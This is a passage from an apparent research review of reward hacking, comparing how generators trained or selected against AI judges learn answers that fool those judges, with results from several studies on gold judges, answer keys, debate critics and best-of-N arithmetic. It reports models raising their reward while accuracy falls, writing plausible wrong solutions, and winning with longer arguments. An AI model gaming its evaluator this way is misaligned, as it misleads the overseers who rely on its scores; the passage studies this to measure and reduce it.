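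A gold judge gives stronger evidence of damage than of improvement. If a generator's gold score falls while its own judge's score rises, the generator has almost certainly learned something that a better judge would reject. The small judge usually learned from the gold judge and often belongs to the same model family, so the two are likely to share some mistakes and the experiment probably understates the damage. A high gold score is much weaker evidence, because it could reflect real quality or a mistake that both judges make. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their design leaves out any gap between the gold judge's labels and what people want.

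An example from their paper makes the gap easy to see. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model with 12 million parameters chose the answers:

| Candidates | Selected answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

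The gold scores ranked the answer selected from 30,000 candidates as the best of the four, but a person would have preferred the sponge answer. One question proves little, since the gold scores follow a clean curve only when averaged over many questions. However, that average also includes any such mistakes in the gold scores.

A gold judge that evaluates one or two answers at a time also can't detect problems that appear only across many answers. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one of their successful runs began with the same line, though each story could still win its own comparison. That run used a non-reasoning judge and a generator, each with 4 billion parameters.

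A developer who already uses the strongest judge available has no gold judge to check it against. The experiments use a stronger model to check a weaker judge, so applying their results to the strongest judge means assuming that its errors behave like those of smaller judges.

#### Experiments with an answer key

As in the reranking experiments, scoring against an answer key avoids the mistakes that judges share. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. They used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and the answer key only to measure the results.

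The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself, and the generator started slightly below that. Training against the judge raised the generator's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, so a generator can learn to outperform the judge that trains it. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so replacing this judge with a perfect one would have added less than 5 points to the peak. Avoiding the decline would have been the larger benefit, because a developer without an answer key can't see where accuracy peaks.

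An alternative to replacing the judge is to help it. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to also act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and held up for many more steps. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing longer arguments.

The grade-school maths experiments by Wang give a measure of how thoroughly training fools each judge. The measure is the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. With the smaller of the two generators, late in training, it was:

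| Judge | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B) | 82% | 37% |
| Llama-3 (3B, 8B) | 83% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 (1B, 7B) | 99% | 85% |

The larger judge did better in every family, but the choice of family mattered as much. At about the same size, training fooled the OLMo-2 judge more than twice as thoroughly as the Qwen one. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less thoroughly (rank correlation −0.69). This estimate comes from only 12 combinations of judge and generator and is very uncertain (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Still, it suggests that the failure of agreement scores in the gpt-oss-120b experiment may not generalise, especially since the judges in that experiment varied much less in measured agreement.

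An answer key can also show whether a stronger judge catches the mistakes that a weaker one rewards. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that it often doesn't. Models trained on judgements made without a reference answer learned to write plausible wrong solutions, which stronger judges and groups of judges often accepted too. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before reading the solution cut the share of wrong solutions it accepted from 72% to 1%. For problems that the judge can solve, changing the procedure may help more than changing the judge.

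### Why selection puts less pressure on a judge than training

Most of the severe failures above come from training, whereas the earlier experiments with larger judges mostly used a single round of selection. A judge that fails under training may still be safe for selection. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that best-of-N can only return an answer the unchanged generator has just written, while training can make a very rare kind of answer common.

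The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the generator writes a certain kind of bad answer with probability p, and the judge always gives it the highest score. Best-of-N returns such an answer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

If p is one in a million, best-of-30 returns such an answer about 3 times in 100,000. Training that rewards these answers whenever they appear could, in principle, make the generator write them every time. Its KL distance from the original generator would then be log(1,000,000), or 13.8, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. Best-of-N would need nearly 3 million candidates to reach the same distance.

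Each training step also starts from the generator that the last step produced, so a small shift towards the judge's weak spots makes the next shift easier, and what the generator learns on one prompt carries over to others. Selection starts afresh with every prompt. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

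Distance is a poor way to compare the two methods, though. Reinforcement learning had to move much further than best-of-N for the same gain, partly because some of its changes had nothing to do with the reward. Its gold score followed a different curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of distance, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked fairly similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Training can do more harm than selection partly because it gets further in both directions.

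Limiting the distance during training has not reliably fixed the problem. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and all four runs ended in reward hacking. In creative writing, the loosest of five settings gave the highest gold rating.

Refreshing the judge may work better. If a developer splits a training run into k equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

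$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

The gain is largest for reward models with a high β, which are the most prone to overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions, including that α and β are the same in every part, and did not test it.

It is less clear how the generator's size affects the pressure. In the 2022 experiments, gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one. In the creative-writing study, however, an 8-billion-parameter generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked after about 130 steps, while a 4-billion-parameter generator peaked after about 320 with the same judge. With a non-reasoning judge of the same size, larger generators did better.

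Selection also protects only against rare flaws. If one answer in ten has a flaw that the judge always scores highest, best-of-30 returns a flawed answer 96% of the time, without any training. Wahi points out that, in general, a small shift in the generator's output can do great harm if the judge misjudges answers close to what the generator already writes, while a large shift can be harmless if the judge scores the resulting answers correctly. The translation metrics that selected badly wrong sentences did so in a single round of best-of-N.
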